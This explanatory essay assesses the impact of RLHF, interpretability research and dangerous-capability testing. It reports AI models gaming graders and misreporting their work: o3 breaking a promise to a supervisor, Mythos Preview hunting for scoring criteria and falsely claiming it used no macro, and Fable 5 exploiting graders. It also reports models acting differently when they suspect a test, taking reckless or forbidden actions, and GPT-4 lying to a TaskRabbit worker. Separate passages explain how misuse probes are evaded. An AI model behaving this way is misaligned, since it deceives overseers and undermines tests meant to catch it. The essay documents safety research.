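Later results mostly fit Christiano's claim that RLHF made models more useful without adding much to the abilities that make them dangerous. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues at Meta fine-tuned a model, LIMA, on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no RLHF. People judged its responses equal to or better than those of text-davinci-003 in 65% of comparisons, although LIMA started from a different base model. OpenAI reported the same year that GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions before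 RLHF and 74.0% after.

Habryka's better evidence was the chatbot that Microsoft added to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. It insulted and threatened some users, and sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal name. Relying on guesses by the writer Gwern Branwen, Habryka took Sydney as an example of what the best alternative to RLHF produces, and called the result "economically unviable". He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

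Another participant replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. It often repeated itself, which text-davinci-002 and the early LaMDA did not do, even without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and users planted text online to provoke it. Microsoft first responded by limiting conversations to five exchanges, and it kept the product running, so "unviable" was too strong.

In March 2023 Microsoft confirmed that the Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4, so a weak underlying model can't explain the chatbot's behaviour. OpenAI released its own version of GPT-4 that month, after months of RLHF and other safety work, and it didn't behave like the Bing chatbot. This is a closer comparison than Habryka had at the time, but it can't separate the effect of RLHF from the effects of everything else OpenAI did in those months.

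Sydney does expose a gap in Christiano's argument. Average scores on ordinary questions are a poor guide to how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people try to make it misbehave. One commenter suggested that RLHF improves a model's good responses only a little but does more to prevent bad ones, and that companies care most about the bad ones when deciding whether to launch. The LIMA paper also warned that its model was less robust than commercial products. So RLHF may have mattered more to companies' willingness to release chatbots than the modest difference between OpenAI's two models suggests. That would make RLHF more valuable for safety, but it would also mean that RLHF sped up AI more.

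### What RLHF fixed and what it left

InstructGPT improved on some of GPT-3's everyday faults. When customers asked it to work from a given text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic responses when told to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias. Some of these gains came from supervised training, since the version trained only on written demonstrations made things up even less often than the one with RLHF.

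In RLHF, people reward what they approve of, which may not be what is true or good for them. By 2023 researchers had documented many resulting problems. Casper and colleagues separated the problems that better RLHF could solve, such as careless labelling, from those that would need a different method, such as tasks too hard for people to judge. In one experiment they describe, evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in summaries written by a model. In another, researchers rewarded a robotic hand for seeming to grasp an object, and it learned to place itself between the object and the viewer.

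RLHF can also teach a model to agree with users and to sound confident when it is wrong. Casper and colleagues noted that models without RLHF flatter people too, but reported that RLHF could make the flattery worse in some cases. Christiano accepted a version of this objection, agreeing that a model trained on human ratings will probably look for whatever earns high ratings, including manipulation.

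Even honest, attentive labellers can teach a model the wrong preference, because comparisons record which response won but not by how much. Casper and colleagues imagine one kind of action that is always worth 1, and another that is worth 10 but that evaluators rate correctly only 40% of the time and otherwise rate 0. The second action's average rating is 0.4 × 10 = 4, but it loses 60% of its comparisons with the first, so a reward model trained on those comparisons will score it lower.

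Some critics feared that RLHF would hide problems like these behind polite behavior. Christiano answered that researchers could still study models without RLHF, and that RLHF would make it easier to create realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. His second claim has held up well, though much of the recent evidence comes from a different kind of reinforcement learning.

### Models that side with their grader

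Since 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing code that must pass tests. This isn't RLHF, because people don't need to compare responses, but it raises the same worry that the model will learn to get high scores instead of doing what its developers intended.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research tested for this in partially trained versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. A model whose goal is to please the grader and a model whose goal is to help the user behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness, so the researchers had to make the two goals conflict to tell them apart.

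They did so by changing what the model believed. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code while users or OpenAI's leadership preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. The researchers then measured

grader gap = R(grader prefers f, other party prefers not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, other party prefers f)

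where R is how often the model's code has feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap grew as o3's training went on. When the researchers set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, it changed comparatively little.

The next experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it read any of the documents, so they had not made a truthful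 model deceitful. The experiment showed that the model could keep its promises, and mostly did when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives an example that needed no invented documents. A late version of o3 answered 4 when a user asked for a random odd number and a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones.

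Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. In one model, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In a second, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, it rose from 2 to 15. The main weakness of the o3 result is that it comes from a single training run. The tasks were also mostly short. The versions of o3 studied had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the product customers used.

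Other findings from 2025 and 2026 support the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite work showing that training a model to cheat for reward can make it misbehave in unrelated situations. They also report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where it never mentioned one. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, training against deception generalised worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

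This evidence weakens one reason for confidence in RLHF, though it doesn't show that RLHF caused the problem. A model that behaves well under human judgement may have learned only what the judges want. Christiano expected this kind of failure, which is why he cared more about what would come after RLHF than about RLHF itself.

### Was the head start worth the weeks?

Christiano believed that most effective safety work would happen once researchers had systems close to being dangerous. If so, time lost near the end matters more than time gained in 2018. In a field of a thousand people, reaching dangerous AI a month sooner removes about 83 person-years of work when that work is most useful. The four RLHF papers up to InstructGPT had between six and twenty authors each. Their head start outweighs a month's acceleration only if it made later safety research substantially better. A much smaller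 improvement would be enough if the acceleration was only a few days.

RLHF did lead to further work. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, published within weeks of ChatGPT's release, built directly on it, using an AI model in place of people to compare responses for harmlessness. But Christiano thought the most convincing argument against his work's impact was that he had expected the more ambitious methods that build on RLHF to start giving interesting results with one of the smaller GPT-3 models, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred in model size. Most of those methods didn't work well on the full-size GPT-3 either. Researchers could have waited for larger models, let someone else develop RLHF, and spent the intervening years on safety problems that small models could help them solve.

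## Has interpretability changed any decision about a real model?

Researchers could study interpretability on small models without waiting for RLHF, and developers now apply it to their most capable models. It has helped Anthropic find faults in how it trained its models, and Google uses it to help detect requests for assistance with cyberattacks. There is no public evidence that interpretability findings have ever determined whether a frontier developer trained or released a model.

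Several levels of influence lie between a widely read paper and a cancelled release:

| Level of influence | What would show it | Strongest public case |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Other researchers refer to the work | Research on language processing, 2018–2023 |
| Used in an audit | A developer examines a model's internals before release | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 |
| Used to find and fix a fault | The developer changes its training because of a finding | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
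| Running in a deployed product | The method acts on customers' requests | Google's Gemini, January 2026 |
| Deciding training or release | The developer stops, delays or permits a model because of a finding | None |

Citations and audits count only as uptake of the research, whereas fixing a fault, screening customers' requests or blocking a release counts as a changed decision. These decisions differ greatly in importance.

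### Do other researchers build on it?

In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tried to measure whether interpretability research influences other work, which citations alone don't show. They built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers around two leading conferences on language processing, surveyed 138 people in the field, and classified 556 papers by hand. Researchers in other subfields often cited interpretability work, and many of those surveyed said they relied on its findings and vocabulary. Some had designed new methods because of it. But the most influential papers from outside the subfield mentioned interpretability findings without being driven by them.

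The result is mixed, and less negative than the common complaint that nobody uses interpretability. It covers only research published up to 2023, before developers began reporting on the internals of models they were about to release.

### Models that recognise a test

Before releasing a model, developers put it in honeypots, which are invented situations where it could do something wrong. In one Anthropic honeypot, the model is an assistant at a company and has been passing the company's techniques to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record.

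Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the testing report released with the model, describes 100 honeypots of this kind. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it remarked that the situation looked like a test. This evaluation awareness undermines the result, because a model that behaves well when it recognises a test may behave differently in real use.

To investigate, Anthropic used interpretability in its pre-release tests for the first time. As a model reads each token (a word or part of a word), it represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A single number rarely stands for a single concept, because the model packs in more concepts than it has numbers. A sparse autoencoder tries to unpack them. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and describes each activation as a sum of just a few. In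 the standard version, training minimises

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ, where ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here h is the activation, ĥ is its reconstruction, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ ≥ 0 is how strongly that feature is present, b is a fixed offset, and λ sets the penalty for using many features at once. Researchers or another model then label each feature based on the text that activates it most.

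Anthropic compared an early version of Sonnet 4.5 with the final one. On several sets of honeypots, features labelled "fake or suspicious content" and "machine-generated text" were among those that grew most during training. The model had apparently become better at recognising artificial situations, even when it didn't say so.

The next step was to find out whether this affected behaviour. The researchers took ten such features and added four directions that they had made more simply, by subtracting the activations for one sentence from those for another. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario." While the model worked through the honeypots, they suppressed one direction v at a time by changing every activation:

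h′ = h − αv

They chose α by trial and error, since a small value does nothing and a large one makes the model write nonsense.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also raised misbehaviour from zero to between 1% and 5%, and in the worst cases to 8% or 9%. Ten random features of the same strength produced no misbehaviour, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the increase. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same honeypots without any interference.

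In 50 scenarios that tempted the model to sabotage research, Sonnet 4.5 took one or a few bad actions under suppression, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved in more than 40%. In scenarios about financial crime, misbehaviour stayed at zero. Anthropic concluded that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests, but that the model had also genuinely improved.

Anthropic acknowledged weaknesses in the experiment. A direction meant to capture suspicion may also capture some of the model's ethical caution. Suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning. In the compliance scan scenario, it deleted the files without the deliberation that normally precedes such an action. The results could also appear without any deception, since recognising a test may simply remind a model of its principles.

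Anthropic explained its decision to release Sonnet 4.5 by discussing the model's capabilities, such as whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards those capabilities required. It didn't mention the interpretability results there, although it said elsewhere that the testing as a whole had informed the release. It also didn't say in advance how much misbehaviour under suppression would delay the model. Since the results were fairly reassuring, Anthropic would probably have released Sonnet 4.5 on the same terms without them. The experiment did lead Anthropic to call for more realistic tests and to recommend examining a model's internals as a standard part of testing before release.

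### Tracing faults to their source

During training, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. The investigation used a new tool, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe in detail. A natural language autoencoder consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training minimises

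loss = E‖h − R(z)‖²

where z is the text that the first copy writes about activation h, and R(z) is the second copy's reconstruction. If the reconstruction is good, the text must have carried most of the information in the activation. The finished versions recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries and penalised the writer for drifting too far from normal language. Making the text true is harder, and the explanations often include false details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the prompt. They are more reliable about general themes, especially those that recur over several tokens.

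In one conversation that Opus 4.6 had answered in Russian, the explanations described the user as a Russian speaker well before the only plausible clue, a mention of vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. They found the same pattern in four other languages. They suspected that someone had translated the questions in some training examples into English but left the answers untranslated, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

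Anthropic would very likely have solved this problem without the new tool, which probably saved some time. A chatbot that answers English speakers in Russian is obviously faulty, and no company would want to sell it. An engineer might well have looked for training examples with the question in one language and the answer in another, which software can find automatically.

Another fault from the same audit is a better argument for looking inside the model. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and gave it a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. It could have been deceiving them, or it could have trusted its own arithmetic. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the calculator. They contained references to deception only as it gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judged that it had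 registered the mismatch rather than planned to mislead. A second method, which traces how features influence one another, also showed the model relying on its earlier answer. The transcript alone could not have shown whether the model was being deceptive or trusting its own arithmetic, and the two problems call for different fixes.

The researchers also ran a controlled test on a small model that Anthropic had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. AI agents then tried to work out why the model behaved oddly. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without seeing any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But when agents could search the documents used in the first stage of training, an ordinary text search worked well and the natural language autoencoder added nothing.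 Developers have those documents for their own models, so the tool should be most valuable to outsiders, or to developers who don't know what to search for.

Throughout the later stages of training, Anthropic monitored the internals of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. It listed worrying concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating for reward, and found sparse autoencoder features that matched them. It regularly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Another model grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded false alarms, such as fiction about deceitful characters. People then read the most worrying groups.

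In one flagged transcript, the model searched the computer's files for its scoring criteria while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. In another, it had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it planned this. The workaround worked, but rewarding it could have taught the model to ignore restrictions.

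Anthropic says it sometimes corrected training problems that the monitoring uncovered. This makes Mythos Preview the clearest public case of interpretability changing how a company trained a frontier model. Anthropic never rewarded or punished the model according to its features. That was sensible, because a model trained to keep a feature inactive might learn to misbehave in ways the feature doesn't detect.

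It is uncertain how much Anthropic would have missed without the internal signals. The searches and the emptied files were visible in the transcripts, so a model that read only the text could have flagged them too. In some cases Anthropic traced bad behaviour to its source by searching the training data for a telling phrase or command. The internal signals were most useful where the text revealed little. In one task that prohibited macros (small automated scripts), Mythos Preview used one anyway and added a line to its code declaring that it hadn't. It never mentioned a grader, but the explanations of its activations described the line as a trick to get past one.

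A feature's label can mislead developers about what amplifying it will do. When Anthropic amplified a feature for unsafe code in a transcript where the model had been searching for passwords, the model searched less. Amplifying the feature apparently made the danger so prominent that the model refused to continue.

### From sparse autoencoders to probes at Google

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders before it tested them on a practical problem. *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether the features these autoencoders learn could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. The team compared classifiers built on a few of the features with a linear probe, a much simpler tool that classifies requests from the model's raw activations.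 The probe was almost perfect, even on kinds of request that it hadn't seen in training, and the autoencoder classifiers did worse on those unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap. The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

That December its leader, Neel Nanda, and his colleagues argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that the field should change its approach. For years its most ambitious goal had been to reverse-engineer neural networks, or work out the algorithms inside them, but Nanda's team judged progress disappointing. The team proposed to start instead from a safety problem in a real model, choose a measurable task that stands in for the problem, and use whichever method performs best, even if it doesn't involve the model's internals. They gave Anthropic's work on Sonnet 4.5 as an example.

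*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and reports that Google has used its findings to put such probes into versions of Gemini that customers use. The main attraction of probes is that they cost less than having a second language model check every request, which could double the cost of running the first. A probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed.

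The simplest probe scores a prompt of n tokens by averaging over them:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

where xⱼ is the activation at token j, and w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples. This fails on long prompts. If an attacker hides a 50-token request in 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the request makes up only one part in 18,000 of the average. The simple probe missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues solved this with a probe that scores every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest score, so that harmless text can't dilute a harmful passage. They could train it on short prompts alone, which avoided a 22-fold increase in training costs.

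The table compares the errors of the chosen probe with those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model instructed to do the same job.

| Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Flags an ordinary request | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Flags a harmless question about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses a short attack | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses an attack in a very long prompt | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses an attack spread over a conversation | 26.3% | 13.5% |
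| Misses an attack altered with a known trick | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Misses an attack that another model has disguised | 42.5% | 20.7% |

On an overall measure that gives most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests, the probe's error was 2.6% and Flash's was 2.0%. The probe cost less than one ten-thousandth as much. The researchers also tested a combination that used the probe alone for clear cases and passed doubtful ones to Flash. It did slightly better than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

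The second check matters because attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of every million requests are short attacks. At the rates in the table, the probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 ordinary requests, so only about 1.3% of its alarms would be real. A company can examine all the flagged requests more closely, but refusing them all would turn away too many innocent customers.

Interpretability probably changed how widely Google screens for cyber misuse, but not whether it does. Without probes, Google could have screened prompts with a small text classifier or used a language model on a sample of them. Probes made it much cheaper to check every request. If checking them all with a comparable model would have doubled the cost, the combined system would add only about 2%.

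These probes are an odd success for interpretability, because they can detect a malicious request even though nobody understands how the model represents malice. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them. The published error rates come from test sets, so they don't show how many real attacks the probes have stopped.

### Has it ever decided a release?

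Anthropic has continued to examine its models' internals since Mythos Preview, and the findings have become more troubling. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model released in June, reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a task. Its internals indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressions while taking them. According to a summary of the card by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), about 24% of training episodes in the coding exercises that were easiest to cheat on showed hidden awareness of being graded, and in 6% the model was actively exploiting the grader. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, but these did not block the behaviour that interpretability had revealed.

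The pattern repeated with the next major update, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. An AI investigator with interpretability tools had reviewed transcripts of the model's behavioural tests, and another model had scored them. In 43% of transcripts, the scorer concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Anthropic released the model despite this result, which was higher than the 32%, 35% and 36% for three earlier models.

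These percentages are hard to use without knowing what the model would have done if it hadn't suspected a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) complained that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the new model's behaviour, though it had published such estimates for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview.

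Outsiders roughly estimated the effect of evaluation awareness in a couple of days, using a much simpler method. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 a task that they could complete by cheating, with or without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work covers a single task and is presented as tentative, but it shows that people can detect this effect without access to a model's internals.

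Behavioural tests, however, are limited by what a tester can make a model believe. Telling a model that it is in a test easily makes it more suspicious, but convincing a suspicious model that it isn't in one is much harder, since an assurance that the situation is real may look like part of the test. Suppressing the relevant activations avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on persuading the model.

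In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests. Companies would have had this evidence without any interpretability research.

Interpretability plays a smaller part in Anthropic's formal safety argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives four reasons to think its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden faults that affect everything they do. They include the company's experience with earlier models and the way it trained the current ones. Interpretability contributes to only one of the four, the pre-release alignment assessment, which also relies on behavioural tests. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than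 Anthropic believes. Without interpretability, the argument would have been weaker, but Anthropic might well have reached the same conclusion.

Interpretability may have influenced a release without leaving any public trace. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews each new system card, says he thinks Anthropic judges its risk categories by gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel, although he considers most of the resulting decisions good. If he is right, reassuring interpretability results could make executives more comfortable with a release even if nobody recorded them as a reason, and alarming results could prompt another round of training that the public never hears about.

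Outsiders have had little chance to check these claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for the independent evaluator METR, assessed Anthropic's argument using only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. METR staff have since gained much wider access to the company. For now, outsiders have only Anthropic's account of the repairs it made during Mythos Preview's training, and only Google's account of how its probes perform on customers' requests. Outside researchers can test natural language autoencoders on public models with the code that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released, but they can't repeat the audit of Opus 4.6.

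### What did Chris Olah's group add?

Most of the basic techniques began outside the safety community. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what the layers of a neural network represent. Systems that pass doubtful cases from a classifier that uses little compute to one that uses more go back at least to 2001, when a well-known face detection method used one. Sparse autoencoders have roots in neuroscience, where Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a similar idea in 1996 to explain how cells in the brain respond to images. In 2021 Olshausen and colleagues, including Yann LeCun of Meta, applied it to a language model.

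Companies also have commercial reasons to look inside their models. They want to know why a chatbot changes language or ignores a calculator, and they need cheap ways to block customers who would get them into trouble. Even if nobody had worried about catastrophic risk, some companies would probably have adopted probes for misuse within about a year of when they did, because the method was public, cheap and easy to compare with the alternatives.

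Chris Olah pursued a more ambitious goal for about a decade. At Google and then OpenAI, he and his colleagues tried to reverse-engineer image-recognition networks piece by piece. He co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and his group there turned to language models. In 2022 the group used small artificial networks to study how a model can store more concepts than it has neurons. It then showed that sparse autoencoders could separate those concepts, first in a tiny language model in 2023 and then in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

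Even in this narrower area, others were doing similar work. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues released a similar result a few weeks before Olah's group published its own in 2023. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that another researcher, Chalnev, independently developed a method closely related to the natural language autoencoder while they were working on theirs. If only Olah's group had been absent, the methods might therefore have arrived just a few months later. But Cunningham's team also belonged to the safety community. Without that whole community, the nearest known alternative is the 2021 work by Olshausen and LeCun, which had attracted much less follow-up, and the delay could have been several years.

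The group's larger effect was probably on what a developer does before release. No customer asks a company to check whether its model behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested, and the result can only make the product look worse. All the audits described here come from Anthropic, which Olah helped found and where researchers could work on the company's best models. This is imperfect evidence of his influence, since a company founded by people worried about AI might have tried something similar without him. But it would have needed people who knew how, and in 2021 there were few besides those Olah had taught or inspired.

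Some of those people went elsewhere. Nanda worked in Olah's group at Anthropic before he led Google DeepMind's team, and he co-wrote the paper on Gemini's probes. Probing, the technique that reached Google's customers, derives more from Alain and Bengio's work than from the effort to reverse-engineer neural networks, but several of the people who made it work had come to the problem through that effort.

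## Would AI models be tested for dangerous capabilities without the safety community?

Companies and governments would almost certainly be testing models for hacking ability by now even without the AI safety community. Tests of whether a model can act on its own or evade its overseers would probably have come years later, and so would the custom of letting outsiders test a model before its release. Outsiders can do these tests if a developer lets them run the model, because the tests, unlike interpretability research, don't require access to the model's internals.

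### How an evaluation works

Before releasing Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, Anthropic tested whether the model was close to being able to spread to new computers, acquire money and resist shutdown. Testing this directly on the open internet would have been unsafe, so Anthropic chose five smaller tasks that such a model would need to be able to do. One was to build an imitation of Anthropic's online service at a misspelled web address, and another was to retrain an open-source language model to have a hidden flaw.

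Opus had tools for running code, and each attempt either met a written standard or failed. It would pass a task if it succeeded in at least 10% of its attempts, and passing half the tasks would cross the warning threshold under Anthropic's safety framework. Opus failed at least three of the five tasks, but it completed a simpler version of the imitation service that didn't require registering the web address.

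A result like this depends on how hard the testers try. A model with a true success rate of 10% will fail ten attempts in a row 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Better tools or instructions may also reveal abilities the first testers missed, which is a good reason to set the warning threshold well below the dangerous level.

Short lists of tasks also go out of date as models improve. The evaluator METR uses a measure that can keep rising. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, runs the model on the same set, and fits the curve

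P(success) = σ( β [ log₂ h − log₂ t ] )

where t is how long the task takes a person, β is how sharply the model's success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the same function that turns scores into probabilities in RLHF. The remaining number, h, is the model's time horizon. When t = h the bracket is zero and the model succeeds half the time. OpenAI included this measure among the outside tests of GPT-5, and METR put the model's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. The formula contains no danger level, so somebody still has to decide how long a horizon would be alarming.

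### From ARC Evals to government institutes

METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded after leaving OpenAI in 2021. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, started the project in 2022 under the name ARC Evals. OpenAI and Anthropic let it test early versions of GPT-4 and Claude.

OpenAI described the GPT-4 tests in the system card it released with the model in March 2023. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then gave it tasks such as setting up a language model on a new server. In one episode that newspapers reported, the model messaged a worker on the website TaskRabbit for help with a test designed to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight. ARC still concluded that the versions it tried could not replicate or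 gather resources on their own. It had not tested the final version, nor had it trained the model for these tasks, as a determined attacker might.

The project was tiny, but it set a precedent. OpenAI dates its support for independent tests of early models to the launch of GPT-4. In survey answers that the Future of Life Institute published as *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company listed METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs, and the British and American government institutes as outside testers.

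In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, published in May 2023, Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and 20 co-authors argued for making such tests routine. They listed nine capabilities to look for, including cyberattack, manipulation, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. They proposed that, throughout training, developers test both what a model can do and whether it is inclined to do it, and base decisions about training and release on the results. The co-authors included Christiano, Jade Leung of OpenAI and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

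Governments took up the idea within months. Britain had already promised £100 million for a taskforce on frontier AI. The taskforce hired ARC Evals as a partner and put Christiano on its advisory board, alongside the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, leading companies agreed to let governments test their models before release. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own AI Safety Institute. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it.

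The same few people appear throughout this history. Leung became the British institute's chief technology officer. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind, joined her to lead its research, and Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Early funding was just as concentrated. Open Philanthropy, the largest private funder of AI safety work, recommended about $1.5 million for ARC in 2022, before ARC Evals became independent and took the name METR. METR later received $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from wealthy donors. The British government's first commitment was far larger than either sum, but the government needed people who knew how to run the tests, and most of them had trained at organisations the safety community had funded.

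### Who else would have tested?

Computer security is the field most likely to have developed dangerous capability evaluations without the safety community. Companies have long paid specialists, known as red teams, to attack the companies' systems, and since the 1990s hackers have competed to break into programs and retrieve a hidden string of text called a flag. Giving these tasks to a language model instead of a hacker makes them a dangerous capability evaluation. In December 2023, Meta, which had little to do with the AI safety community, published its own tests of whether language models would help with cyberattacks.

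Biosecurity specialists, too, would probably have tested AI models for dangerous capabilities without the safety community. In 2022 scientists at a small American drug company reported that their software for finding medicines could also propose highly toxic molecules. They had investigated this because a Swiss government laboratory invited them to speak about misuse. That concern did not come from fears of superintelligence, and somebody would surely have gone on to check whether chatbots could be misused in similar ways. However, Open Philanthropy was also a major funder of biosecurity, so without the safety community's money there would have been fewer such specialists.

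Another possible origin of this testing is OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. The company published the model in four sizes over nine months and invited outside researchers to study each stage for misuse, mainly fake news and extremist propaganda. This shows that ordinary worries about misuse could lead a company to bring in outside testers. But OpenAI did not make this a regular practice. It dates the start of independent pre-release testing of its models to four years later, when ARC was available to do it.

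Academic researchers build benchmarks for almost any ability a model might have, and they would have measured how well models write software or complete long tasks even if no one had worried about AI catastrophe. But they usually lack access to unreleased models and a reason to say which scores should worry people.

These alternatives cover some dangers much better than others. The delays below are rough judgements about a world in which AI advanced at the same pace but nobody worked on catastrophic risk from it.

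| What testers look for | Who else would have wanted to know | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Skill at hacking | Security teams, customers, intelligence agencies | Under a year for companies, up to two and a half for governments |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | Biosecurity specialists, defence agencies | One to three years |
| Spreading and surviving without human help | Hardly anyone before companies sold AI agents | Three years or more |
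| Undermining its overseers | Hardly anyone before a public incident | Three years or more |

The estimate for governments covers the period from the Bletchley summit to June 2026, when the United States had its own reasons to start testing. The community made the most difference to the tests in the last two rows, which are also the least settled. The evaluation awareness that Anthropic found in Claude is a much bigger problem for testing whether a model will misbehave than for testing whether it can break into a computer, where the model normally has no reason to hold back.

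### A government that disliked "AI safety"

Events in 2025 and 2026 came close to a natural experiment. On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which included reporting duties for large models. His vice-president told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both institutes continued to test models under their new names.

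Then, in April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, attributes the government's change of policy to this model. Federal agencies rushed to get access to it. The director of the National Economic Council raised the possibility of licensing AI models much as the government approves medicines.

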